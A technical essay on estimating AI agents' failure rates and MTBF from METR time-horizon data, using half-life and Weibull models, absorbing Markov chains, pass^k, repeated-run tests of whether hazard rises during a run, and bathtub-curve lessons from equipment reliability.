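A 50% success rate is too low for most practical work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate the task lengths that an agent can complete more reliably. The model treats a task as a long series of small steps, all of which must succeed, with a constant chance of failure for each minute that a human would need. The 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope, and the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

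$$R(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving the equation for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability $p$ gives

$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The mean life, which is the average amount of human task time before the first failure, is $T_{50}/\ln 2$. For a 12-hour horizon, the results are:

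| Measure | Multiple of the 50% horizon | Length in human task time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean life | 1.44 | 17 hours 19 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% horizon | 0.32 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 0.15 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 0.0145 | 10 minutes |

The uncertainty in the 50% horizon carries over to the other figures. Given the interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, its 99% horizon could be anywhere from under 5 minutes to almost an hour, even if the model of failure is exactly right.

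The conversion also gives a rough estimate of how long high reliability takes to arrive. The 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, possibly shorter since 2024. At seven months per doubling, the delay is about three and a half years. At the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives, it would be about two years.

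Ord compared the model with METR's results for six agents and found that it fitted roughly as well as METR's curve, which has one more parameter. He judged the fit by eye and left a formal test for later work. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant hazard with the same 50% horizon predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Extending METR's type of curve through the two measured points gives a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds, compared with 51 seconds under a constant hazard.

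Those two estimates are reasonably close, but neither has been measured. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result considerably. The assumption of a constant hazard is also in doubt, because in other data the failure rate changes during a run, as the next section explains. The table can give a first guess about which jobs to give an agent, but an assessor should replace it with measurements before relying on the 99% row.

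### Human task time and operating time

The mean life in the table is 17 hours of *human* work, which does not directly measure how long the agent can operate. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because agents take fewer actions and look up less.

An assessor who wants an MTBF in operating hours has to convert the agent's time horizon, which is measured in human working time. Suppose an agent with a 12-hour horizon handles a queue of separate tasks that would each take a human one hour. Under the half-life model it completes 94.4% of them, so it fails about one task in 18. If each task takes the agent 10 minutes, it will fail about once every three operating hours. This figure depends on the size of the tasks and the speed of the agent as well as on the horizon.

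It would also be wrong to treat the whole queue as one long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. For METR, a long task is a single piece of work whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system where each fix exposes another problem.

Human task time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The half-life model, by contrast, would predict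 a sharp drop in success between 2 and 30 minutes for an agent with a short horizon.

The human times also contain errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a revised task suite, and most results stayed within their earlier intervals.

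These findings make the horizon more trustworthy for tracking progress than for predicting failures in a particular job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. An assessor can use horizons to choose which models to try, but should calculate the MTBF from the agent's own work.

### Modelling a run as a chain of states

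A log of individual steps allows a more detailed calculation than a list of successes and failures. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) adapts the absorbing Markov chain, which engineers have used for conventional software since 1980. Each step of a run belongs to a state, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. The run moves from state to state until it reaches success or failure, which are called "absorbing" states because no run leaves them.

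Consider an agent with two ordinary states, normal work and repairing an error. Its log gives these probabilities for what follows each step:

| Current state | Normal work | Repair | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Repair | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The matrix $Q$ contains the movements between the ordinary states. Subtracting it from the identity matrix $I$ and inverting the result gives the fundamental matrix $N$:

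$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.10 \\ 0.60 & 0.20 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = (I-Q)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The inverse is the sum $I + Q + Q^2 + \dots$, whose terms give the chances of being in each state at the start, after one step, after two steps and so on. Each entry of $N$ is therefore an expected number of steps. A run that starts in normal work spends an average of 8 steps there and 1 step in repair, so it lasts 9 steps on average before it succeeds or fails. Multiplying the expected steps in each state by the chance of success from that state, then adding the results, gives an overall chance of success of $8 \times 0.09 + 1 \times 0 = 72\%$. The same calculation gives a chance of failure of $8 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.20 = 28\%$.

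If the agent starts a new run after each one ends, it fails once every $1/0.28$, or 3.6, runs on average. At 9 steps per run, its MTBF is 32 steps. This is longer than the nine steps of a single run because most runs end in success.

The chain can also predict the effect of a limit on the number of steps. If $s$ is the column of success probabilities, here 0.09 and 0, the chance of succeeding within $d$ steps is the first entry of

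$$(I - Q^d)\,N\,s$$

For this agent it is 51% with a limit of 10 steps and 66% with a limit of 20. An engineer can estimate the effect of a repair in the same way. Suppose a backup tool halves the chance of failing from the repair state, to 0.10, and sends the runs that no longer fail there back to normal work. Recalculating $N$ gives a success rate of 80%, up from 72%, with one extra step per run. The engineer would still need to test the real agent, since a new tool may change its behaviour elsewhere.

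To build a chain from real logs, Tran-Truong and Le describe each step by features such as the type of tool, an error code or whether the agent is retrying. A clustering program groups similar steps into states. They then count the moves between states and add one to each count, so that a move absent from a small sample does not get a probability of zero. Estimates for rarely visited states remain uncertain. In one of their examples, the chance of succeeding directly from a retry was 3.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 9.2%.

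A Markov chain assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. This is a strong assumption for a language model, which reads the record of its earlier steps and may behave differently on a fifth retry than on a first. Tran-Truong and Le test it by comparing the chain with one that also takes the previous state into account, and by comparing the predicted and observed numbers of steps before success. If either check fails, they advise dividing up the data or redefining the states before using the chain.

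Both checks are necessary. In 15 sets of runs generated so that the next step depended on the previous two, comparing the times to success never detected this dependence, while comparing the two kinds of chain detected it in all 15.

For their main test, they generated 400 runs for each of seven simulated agent systems, fitted a chain to half the runs and predicted the other half. The predicted and observed success curves differed by at most 5.3 percentage points. But the program that generated the runs was an absorbing Markov chain with some noise added, so the test shows that the method can recover such a chain from 200 runs, not that real agents behave like one. Assessors can use the method for agents with clearly separable steps if they run both checks on their own logs.

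### Retries and time spent recovering

The agent in the two-state example makes many more errors than its MTBF of 32 steps reflects, because that figure counts only failed runs. It enters the repair state from normal work 0.8 times per run on average and recovers from three in four of these errors. Counting every error, including those it repairs, lowers the MTBF to about 10 steps.

Customers may care only about the first figure, but the second shows how much the agent depends on recovering from errors. If every error became fatal, for instance because the provider withdrew a backup search tool, the agent's success rate would drop from 72% to 45%. An assessor who logged only final outcomes would not see this risk.

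*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) proposes measuring recovery time, which is how long a group of cooperating agents takes to notice that its work has gone off course, choose a response and carry it out. In a simulation of 200 runs, a program searched news articles and raised an alarm when the best match was too poor. It then replanned, retried a tool, returned to an earlier state or asked for human approval, with simulated delays. The median recovery time was 6.21 seconds, and the mean time between faults was 6.73 seconds.

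The paper combines these figures as $1 - 6.21/6.73$, which is about 0.08, and concludes that about 8% of the running time went on correction. The standard availability formula gives a very different answer:

$$\frac{6.73}{6.73 + 6.21} = 52\%$$

The system was working normally about half the time and recovering for the other half. Or proves that the combined ratio is a lower limit on availability, so 8% is the least time the system could have spent working, and cannot be the share it spent on repairs. (Both calculations use the median recovery time in place of the mean, so they are approximate.)

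The simulated delays are not evidence about real agents, since human approval took about 12 seconds in the simulation and a real supervisor could take much longer. The measure is still useful for an agent that has to respond quickly, because one that retries a payment for 20 minutes before succeeding may have lost the customer. The log for such an agent should include every detected error, whether the agent recovered, and how long recovery took.

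### Tasks always solved and tasks never solved

An average can also combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it never completes. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An MTBF of two tasks would mislead a customer whose work resembles either of the first two groups, because the agent would complete all of their tasks or none of them.

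Repeating the same tasks reveals the difference. The measure pass^k is the probability that $k$ separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If $p$ is the chance of success on a particular task, then

$$\text{pass}^k = E[p^k]$$

If every task has the same $p$, this is simply the average success rate raised to the power $k$. Otherwise it is higher, as Tran-Truong and Le show, because the tasks that always succeed keep it up. Suppose the mixed third of GPT-5's tasks each had a 50% chance of success. Compared with an agent that has a 50% chance on every task, the results would be:

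| Runs that must all succeed | Every task at 50% | One third always, one third never, one third at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 33.5% |

GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a success rate of 61% for a single run of the retail tasks and 25% for eight runs in a row. If every task had been equally difficult, the second figure would have been only 2%, so much of the agent's success came from tasks it could do dependably. However, it failed at least one of eight attempts on three quarters of the tasks, which is a poor result for a shop that receives the same kinds of request every day.

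To estimate pass^k from $n$ runs of a task with $c$ successes, an assessor can calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With five successes in six runs, the estimate for $k = 3$ is 10/20, or 50%. Cubing the observed success rate of 5/6 would give 58%, but this method overestimates on average because chance variation in a small sample inflates the cube. The assessor then averages the estimates over all tasks.

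An agent can have a very high average score and still be unreliable on many tasks. Suppose it always succeeds on 80% of its tasks and has an 85% chance of success on each of the others. Its average score on single runs is 97%, but its pass^8 is only 85%. Running each task once would produce about three failures per hundred tasks, but users cannot fully depend on the agent for 20 of those hundred.

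The size of that drop depends partly on the requirement, since an agent has more chances to fail when it must succeed on more runs or on reworded versions of a task. A pass^k figure should therefore come with the value of $k$ and a description of what changed between runs. Ideally, $k$ reflects actual use. If a customer submits the same type of report every working day, pass^20 is the chance of getting through four weeks without a failure, provided the reports are equally difficult.

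### One MTBF for several kinds of work

The effect of task length varies with the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks ranged from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two software setups, producing 23,392 completed runs. The researchers divided every task into weighted parts and gave partial credit, so an agent that diagnosed a fault without repairing it still earned some points.

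Average scores with the simpler setup were:

| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software scores fell by half, while document scores barely changed. This is partly because a document task that takes a human 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25. An agent needs very few steps to read what takes a person a long time. These scores cannot be used directly to calculate an MTBF because they are not probabilities of complete success, but they show that a failure rate measured on document work would be a poor guide to failures on long software tasks.

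Which agent is more reliable can depend on the kind of work. On tasks of over 30 minutes, GLM-4.5 Air completed 77.3% of the software tasks and 50.0% of the web research, while Llama 3.3 70B completed 12.1% and 68.2%. For a customer whose work consists of these two kinds of task, Llama fails less often only if software makes up less than about 22% of the work.

The differences were smaller for some of the stronger models. Kimi K2.5 completed 79% to 84% of the longer tasks in each of the three fields. The study did not include the leading closed models, which Khanal and colleagues expected to be more reliable, so the averages in the table may exaggerate the gap for a current agent. The gap may still exist, however, and an assessor can check by calculating a separate failure rate for each kind of work.

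The mix of tasks can also change by accident during a test. In a trial run, Khanal and colleagues used three models through free accounts with daily limits. The accounts reached their limits after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated the apparent success rates by up to 15%. If a log counted only completed runs, a model would look better the earlier its account reached the limit.

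An assessor combining several kinds of work can average their failure rates but not their MTBFs. The shop's refund agent has one serious failure per 1,000 ordinary returns, one per 250 requests about damaged goods, and one per 31 requests involving gift cards or split payments. Averaging these three figures, weighted by each kind's share of October's requests, gives 839 runs between failures, two and a half times the true figure. The correct MTBF is the reciprocal of the overall failure rate. October's rate of 0.3% gives 333 runs, and January's 0.77% gives 130.

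## Testing whether the failure rate stays constant during a run

An agent's MTBF or half-life, measured on runs of one length, predicts its success on runs of another length only if the hazard stays constant as a run goes on. Consider three imaginary agents that each complete half of the tasks that take a human 12 hours. Their hazards follow Weibull distributions with different shapes:

| Shape $k$ | Hazard during a run | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on 48-hour tasks |
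|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 37 seconds | 1 hour 49 minutes | 20% |
| 1 | Constant | 10 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes | 6% |
| 1.5 | Rises | 43 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes | 0.4% |

The figures come from the Weibull formula, written in terms of the 50% horizon $T_{50}$:

$$R(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the half-life model. The first agent is the best of the three for very long tasks and the worst for short ones.

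The shape of the hazard curve also affects how to organise a long job. Suppose a company could replace its agent with a fresh copy every hour without losing any information. If the hazard rises during a run, the replacements would prevent failures. If it falls, they would cause failures, because each copy would go through the most dangerous period again. If it is constant, they would make no difference.

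### Fitting a Weibull curve to success rates

Taking logarithms of the Weibull formula twice turns it into a straight line:

$$\ln(-\ln R(t)) = k \ln t - k \ln \theta$$

An assessor can plot the left side against $\ln t$ and read $k$ from the slope. Two points are enough for a rough estimate:

$$k \approx \frac{\ln(\ln R_2 / \ln R_1)}{\ln(t_2/t_1)}$$

METR's 80% and 50% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 and 59 minutes, give a Weibull shape $k$ of 0.83. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons across models, which corresponds to $k$ from 0.82 down to 0.63. With a constant hazard ($k = 1$), the 80% horizons would be only 3.1 times shorter. A proper fit uses all the tasks and gives an interval for $k$. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with a constant hazard.

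Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January 2026 and found shape parameters of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans. The following month, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned his earlier hypothesis of a constant hazard because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

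Newer models had longer horizons mainly because their hazard rate was lower throughout, while the shape parameter changed little. Humans had a lower shape parameter, so they would do better than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. On tasks four times as long as the horizon, a shape parameter of 0.37 gives a 31% success rate, compared with 20% for 0.6.

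Ord also warned that METR's type of curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves nearly agree around the 50% horizon, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve. Anyone who needs 99% reliability therefore gets very different estimates from two curves that fit the available data about equally well.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Inferring a falling hazard from these fits has a more basic problem. Engineers testing fuel pumps can watch each pump until it fails, but METR's curve compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks. If tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, the average curve can seem to show a falling hazard even if no task has one.

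Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. On an easy task, the agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour's worth of human work without failing. On a hard task the chance is 50%, and the hazard is constant in both cases.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Constant hazard predicted from one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
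| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 24% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 6% |

A Weibull curve through the first and last averages has a shape of 0.70, well within Hamilton's range for leading models. Almost all the successes at eight hours come from easy tasks, which have a low hazard from the start. An agent working on a hard task is just as likely to fail in its fourth hour as in its first.

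A customer whose work has the same mix of easy and hard tasks can still use the average curve to estimate that the agent will complete 22% of the eight-hour ones. But the curve doesn't show that a given run becomes less likely to fail after the first hour, so it doesn't justify leaving the agent alone from then on.

Demographers have known about this effect for decades, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He also suggested it might explain the unusual human curve, since METR's human results combine people of different abilities.

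Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the stronger result that if the average curve is a Weibull with shape 0.6, the tasks behind it could all share any shape of 0.6 or higher, given a suitable spread of difficulty. A fitted shape is therefore only a lower limit on the shape within tasks, and it can't rule out a hazard that rises during every task. In one simulation, the fitted shape was 0.53 even though the hazard was constant within each task.

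METR's logistic curve has the same problem. The curve is compatible with a constant hazard in every task if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. The ratios in METR's original results, between a sixth and a quarter, meet this condition. More tasks of the same kind would make the curve more precise but would not solve the problem.

### Running each task twice

Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. In the two-group example, suppose the agent attempts every two-hour task twice, starting from scratch each time. It succeeds both times on 66% of the easy tasks (0.81 squared) and 6% of the hard ones (0.25 squared), for an average of 36%.

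That is also the average for a single run of a four-hour task. With a constant hazard, two separate two-hour runs carry the same risk as one four-hour run. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it holds for any mixture of them that is the same at both lengths.

If the hazard fell during a run, the second half of a four-hour run would be safer than the first. The chance of one four-hour run succeeding would then be higher than the chance of two separate two-hour runs both succeeding. The single-run success rate would fall to the double-success rate at two hours only for tasks longer than four hours. With a rising hazard, the two rates would match at a task length of less than four hours.

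The test is therefore to find the length at which one run is as risky as two runs of length $t$. If it is $2t$, the hazard is constant. For a Weibull hazard with shape $k$, the matching length is $2^{1/k}t$:

$$m_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the average single-run success rate and $m_2(t)$ is the share of tasks on which two runs both succeed (pass^2). The multiplier is 4 for a shape of 0.5, 2 for a constant hazard and 1.41 for a shape of 2.

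The formula follows from the chance of success on one task, $e^{-zt^k}$, where $z$ is the task's difficulty. The chance of two successes is the square of this:

$$e^{-2zt^k} = e^{-z(2^{1/k}t)^k}$$

The right-hand side is the chance of one success on a task of the same difficulty that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. The relationship holds for every value of $z$, so it still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks.

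A similar formula applies to more than two runs. Ruiqi Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which the 50% horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard would make it 4 times shorter, so these figures correspond to a shape of about 1.6.

### Results from METR's repeated runs

Ruiqi Zhao applied the two-run test to two public releases of METR's data. The older has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the newer has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. They share 155 tasks and some runs, so the newer release is not an independent check on the older one.

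No model showed evidence of a falling hazard. In dozens of variations of the analysis, covering 33 models in the older release and 20 in the newer, no 95% interval for the shape parameter lay entirely below 1. This result alone doesn't rule out a falling hazard, since many of the intervals included values both above and below 1.

For the five models in the older release with horizons of at least 100 minutes, there was evidence against a falling hazard. Converted from the paper's estimates of $1/k$, their shapes were:

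| Model | Estimated shape $k$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.7 | 1.3 to 5.1 |
| o3 | 2.6 | 1.3 to 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.3 | 1.9 to 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 to 6.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.1 | 1.6 to 33 |

These figures compare only runs that METR started in different batches. Runs launched together may fail together, for example because of a server fault, and this extra agreement would make the hazard seem to rise. Using separate batches avoids this problem unless a fault persists from one batch to the next.

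The newer release gives a less clear answer. When the analysis included every task, nine of its ten leading models had intervals entirely above 1. None of the ten did when it included only tasks that METR had timed with human attempts, and neither did any of the six models that could be analysed on tasks with estimated times. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also moved closer to 1. The median shape across all eligible models was 1.5 with every task, 1.3 with measured times and 1.0 with estimated times. Ruiqi Zhao suggests that changes in the mix of tasks or errors in the human times might explain the difference, but has not established either.

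The results also depend on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm:

- Runs of the same task in different batches succeed or fail independently, once the task's difficulty is taken into account.
- The spread of difficulty is the same for short tasks as for long ones.
- METR's choice of which tasks to rerun doesn't distort that spread.
- The average success rate follows METR's logistic curve.

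The conclusion about whether the hazard rises or falls does not depend on a Weibull distribution. Purely random errors in the human times would tend to hide a rising hazard rather than create the appearance of one. However, the paper tests many models without correcting for the number of tests.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the shape can be interpreted as a change in the failure rate *during* a run only if an eight-hour task behaves like a four-hour task that continues for another four hours. METR never gave an agent the same task at two lengths, so its data cannot be used to test this assumption.

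GPT-5 always completed some tasks near its horizon and never completed others. This agreement between runs raises the estimated shape. But an agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail a task every time, even if its risk of error never increases as it works. Longer tasks may be more likely to require a skill that the agent lacks. Ruiqi Zhao accepts that the data are consistent with both this explanation and a rising hazard.

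The results therefore remove the support for assuming that a long run becomes safer as it continues, but they do not provide a reliable value of $k$ for predicting an agent's failures. Until someone has measured $k$ for a particular agent, its MTBF is safest to use for runs about as long as those in the test.

### Watching for errors at each step

Some experiments score every step of a run, so they don't need human task times. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models did the first turn almost perfectly, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best in the main test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

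The researchers scored each turn by whether the model changed the total correctly, even if the total was already wrong. The falling accuracy therefore includes turns after a first error. To isolate the effect of earlier errors, they edited the record of earlier answers that the models could see. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did on turn 100. A model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

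*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found a similar decline in older and smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. The first error tended to occur about a third of the way through, and the models rarely recovered from it. Mittal interprets the decline as a rising hazard.

However, accuracy can fall during a run even when the hazard of first failure is constant. If an agent has a 2% chance of error on each step until its first error, and 50% accuracy afterwards, its average accuracy across runs is 98% on step 1, 68% on step 50 and 56% on step 100. The decline comes entirely from the growing share of runs that already contain an error.

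In 28 of Mittal's 36 combinations of model and task, success fell with length roughly as a constant hazard would predict, and this curve fit better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. A constant hazard of first error, with poor performance afterwards, could explain both this curve and the falling accuracy that Mittal also found.

If one error ruins the task, an assessor needs to measure the hazard of the first error. If the agent can correct its mistakes, later errors matter too, so the assessor needs to measure the failure intensity within the run.

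The evidence on first errors is more mixed. When Sinha and colleagues gave models an error-free history, most still did somewhat worse on turn 100 than on turn 1. But the decline was smaller in larger models, and the largest, with over 200 billion parameters, remained almost perfect. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured the hazard of first error directly. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records in each of 20 runs. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers and recognise whether the code had appeared before. The hazard of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the rest. The model never made a counting error, and its copying and adding errors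 showed no clear increase.

Part of the rise came from the design of the task. Codes that reappeared after 150 or 300 steps could only do so late in a run, and the model often missed them. It did not become worse at recognising codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, but it wrongly reported a new code as a duplicate 39 times in the second half of the runs, compared with once in the first half. Among steps with no earlier error of any kind, the error rate also rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. This twelvefold increase is based on only eight errors.

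The counter had otherwise never failed, but it failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record. A failure rate that is constant in one configuration may therefore change when an engineer adds a memory system that inserts its own text.

The clearest departures from a constant hazard come from simple tasks that researchers can make longer without changing the kind of work. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on replacing letters, adding numbers or multiplying strings of quantum operators. Each task repeated the same operation many times in one reply, without tools. In all 19 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell faster with length than a constant error rate would predict. Of the four alternatives to the constant-rate curve that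 the researchers tried, a Weibull-type curve fitted best in 14 combinations.

To measure how suddenly success collapsed, they took the difference between the lengths at which the success rate fell to 80% and to 20%, and divided it by the length at which it was 50%. A constant hazard gives a ratio of 2, while the observed ratios ranged from 0.61 to 1.55. For a Weibull curve, these correspond to shape parameters of roughly 3.1 to 1.3.

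Splitting the work also helped, as we would expect if the hazard rises during a run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro split each multiplication into two parts and did them separately, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136, and with three parts it rose to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less, and sometimes nothing, because it made mistakes when it put the parts back together.

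These results still don't show where in a reply the errors occur. On a long string, a model might become less accurate towards the end, or it might be less accurate on every letter from the start. Both would make the success rate fall faster with length than a constant hazard predicts, but only the first involves a hazard that rises during the run.

### The same task at several lengths

A decisive experiment would be to give an agent the same task at several lengths and run each version many times. Ruiqi Zhao proposes versions that share a beginning, so that a two-hour version is the first half of a four-hour one. For example, a software project could stop once the database works, once the server works, or once the whole application works, with a reliable test at each point.

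If an agent succeeds on 80% of runs at two hours, a constant hazard predicts 64% at four hours. A Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, which means a falling hazard, predicts 71%, and a shape of 1.5, which means a rising hazard, predicts 53%. Because the comparison is within one project, a mixture of easy and hard projects cannot produce a false result.

Telling these predictions apart would take many runs. With 20 runs at each length of one project, the standard error of the difference between the observed and predicted rates is about 18 percentage points. With 40 such projects, it falls to about 3 points. The researchers should calculate the prediction separately for each project, using pairs of runs as in the pass^2 estimate, before averaging over projects.

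They should also record the step at which each run first goes wrong, to calculate the hazard at each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to analyse such records for a different event, an agent's first claim, which ends its part in an episode. The paper uses a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each step and treats agents that make no claim in 20 steps as censored, like light bulbs still working at the end of a test.

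For first errors, the regression should also account for differences between projects. Hard projects drop out early and leave the easy ones, so without this adjustment the estimated hazard will again show a false fall. Mixing hard and easy projects can never create a false rise, so a rising hazard in the combined data is stronger evidence than a falling one.

Finally, researchers could insert an error at a chosen step in some runs and leave matching runs unaltered. If the agent then makes more new errors in the altered runs than in the matching ones, it is self-conditioning. If it returns to the correct path, it can recover. The unaltered runs would show whether the risk of a first error rises as a run goes on.

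## Early failures and wear-out over a deployment's life

A company that keeps an agent in the same job for months needs to know when the agent is most likely to fail. It should supervise instances closely for the first few weeks if new ones fail most, and restart or replace them on a schedule if old ones do. The bathtub curve predicts high failure rates both early and late, with a lower rate in between, but very little of the equipment engineers have studied follows the whole curve.

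### How many machines follow the curve

Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, described six ways in which the failure rate of airline equipment changes with age. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) compares United Airlines' figures with those of two later studies. The percentages are shares of the types of equipment examined:

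| How the failure rate changes with age | United Airlines (1968) | Swedish study (1973) | US Navy (1982) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High at first, then level or slowly rising, then wear-out (the bathtub) | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Level or slowly rising, then wear-out | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| Slowly rising, with no clear wear-out age | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Low at first, then a quick rise to a level rate | 7% | 11% | 6% |
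| Level throughout | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| High at first, then level or slowly rising | 68% | 66% | 29% |

Early failures were common in all three studies, with 72%, 69% and 32% of the equipment starting with a high failure rate (the sum of the first and last rows). Wear-out at a definite age was rarer, at 6%, 4% and 20%.

NASA attributes the difference to complexity. A tyre or a brake pad wears out because one physical process uses it up at a fairly predictable rate. A complex machine has hundreds of parts that fail for different reasons at different ages, so it has no particular age at which it wears out. Overhauling such a machine on a schedule often makes it less reliable, because the work brings back the early failures it had already got past.

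Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, also questioned the left side of the curve, concluding that a practical hazard rate is unlikely to fall right from the start. One possible reason is that defects can take time to cause failures. Every unit is working at age zero, so $R(0) = 1$ and the hazard equals the density $f(0)$. If a defect needs some time to cause a failure, that density is zero, and the hazard has to rise before it can fall. For example, an accounting agent that lacks permission to close the monthly books cannot fail for that reason until the end of the month, so a company that monitors it closely for only the first week will stop too early.

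*An Assessment of Validity of the Bathtub Model Hazard Rate Trends* (Gaonkar, Patil and colleagues, 2021) reviewed experiments and field failures in electronics and advised engineers not to assume any shape for the hazard in advance. That advice applies even more to agents, because there are no field records for them comparable to United's.

### Burn-in and staged release

Manufacturers deal with early failures through burn-in, running every unit for a while before shipping and discarding those that fail. Burn-in works when a batch contains a group of defective units among normal ones, which is usually the case, according to *Continuous mixtures with bathtub-shaped failure rates*.

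Suppose 5% of a batch of pumps have a bad seal and a hazard of 0.05 per hour, while the rest have a hazard of 0.0001 per hour. Without burn-in, a customer's pump has a 5.9% chance of failing in its first 100 hours. If the maker runs every pump for 48 hours and ships only the survivors, the chance drops to 1.5%, because about nine in ten of the pumps with bad seals fail at the factory. Burn-in would not lower the chance if all the pumps had the same constant hazard, and if the hazard rose with age, it would use up the hours when the pumps are least likely to fail.

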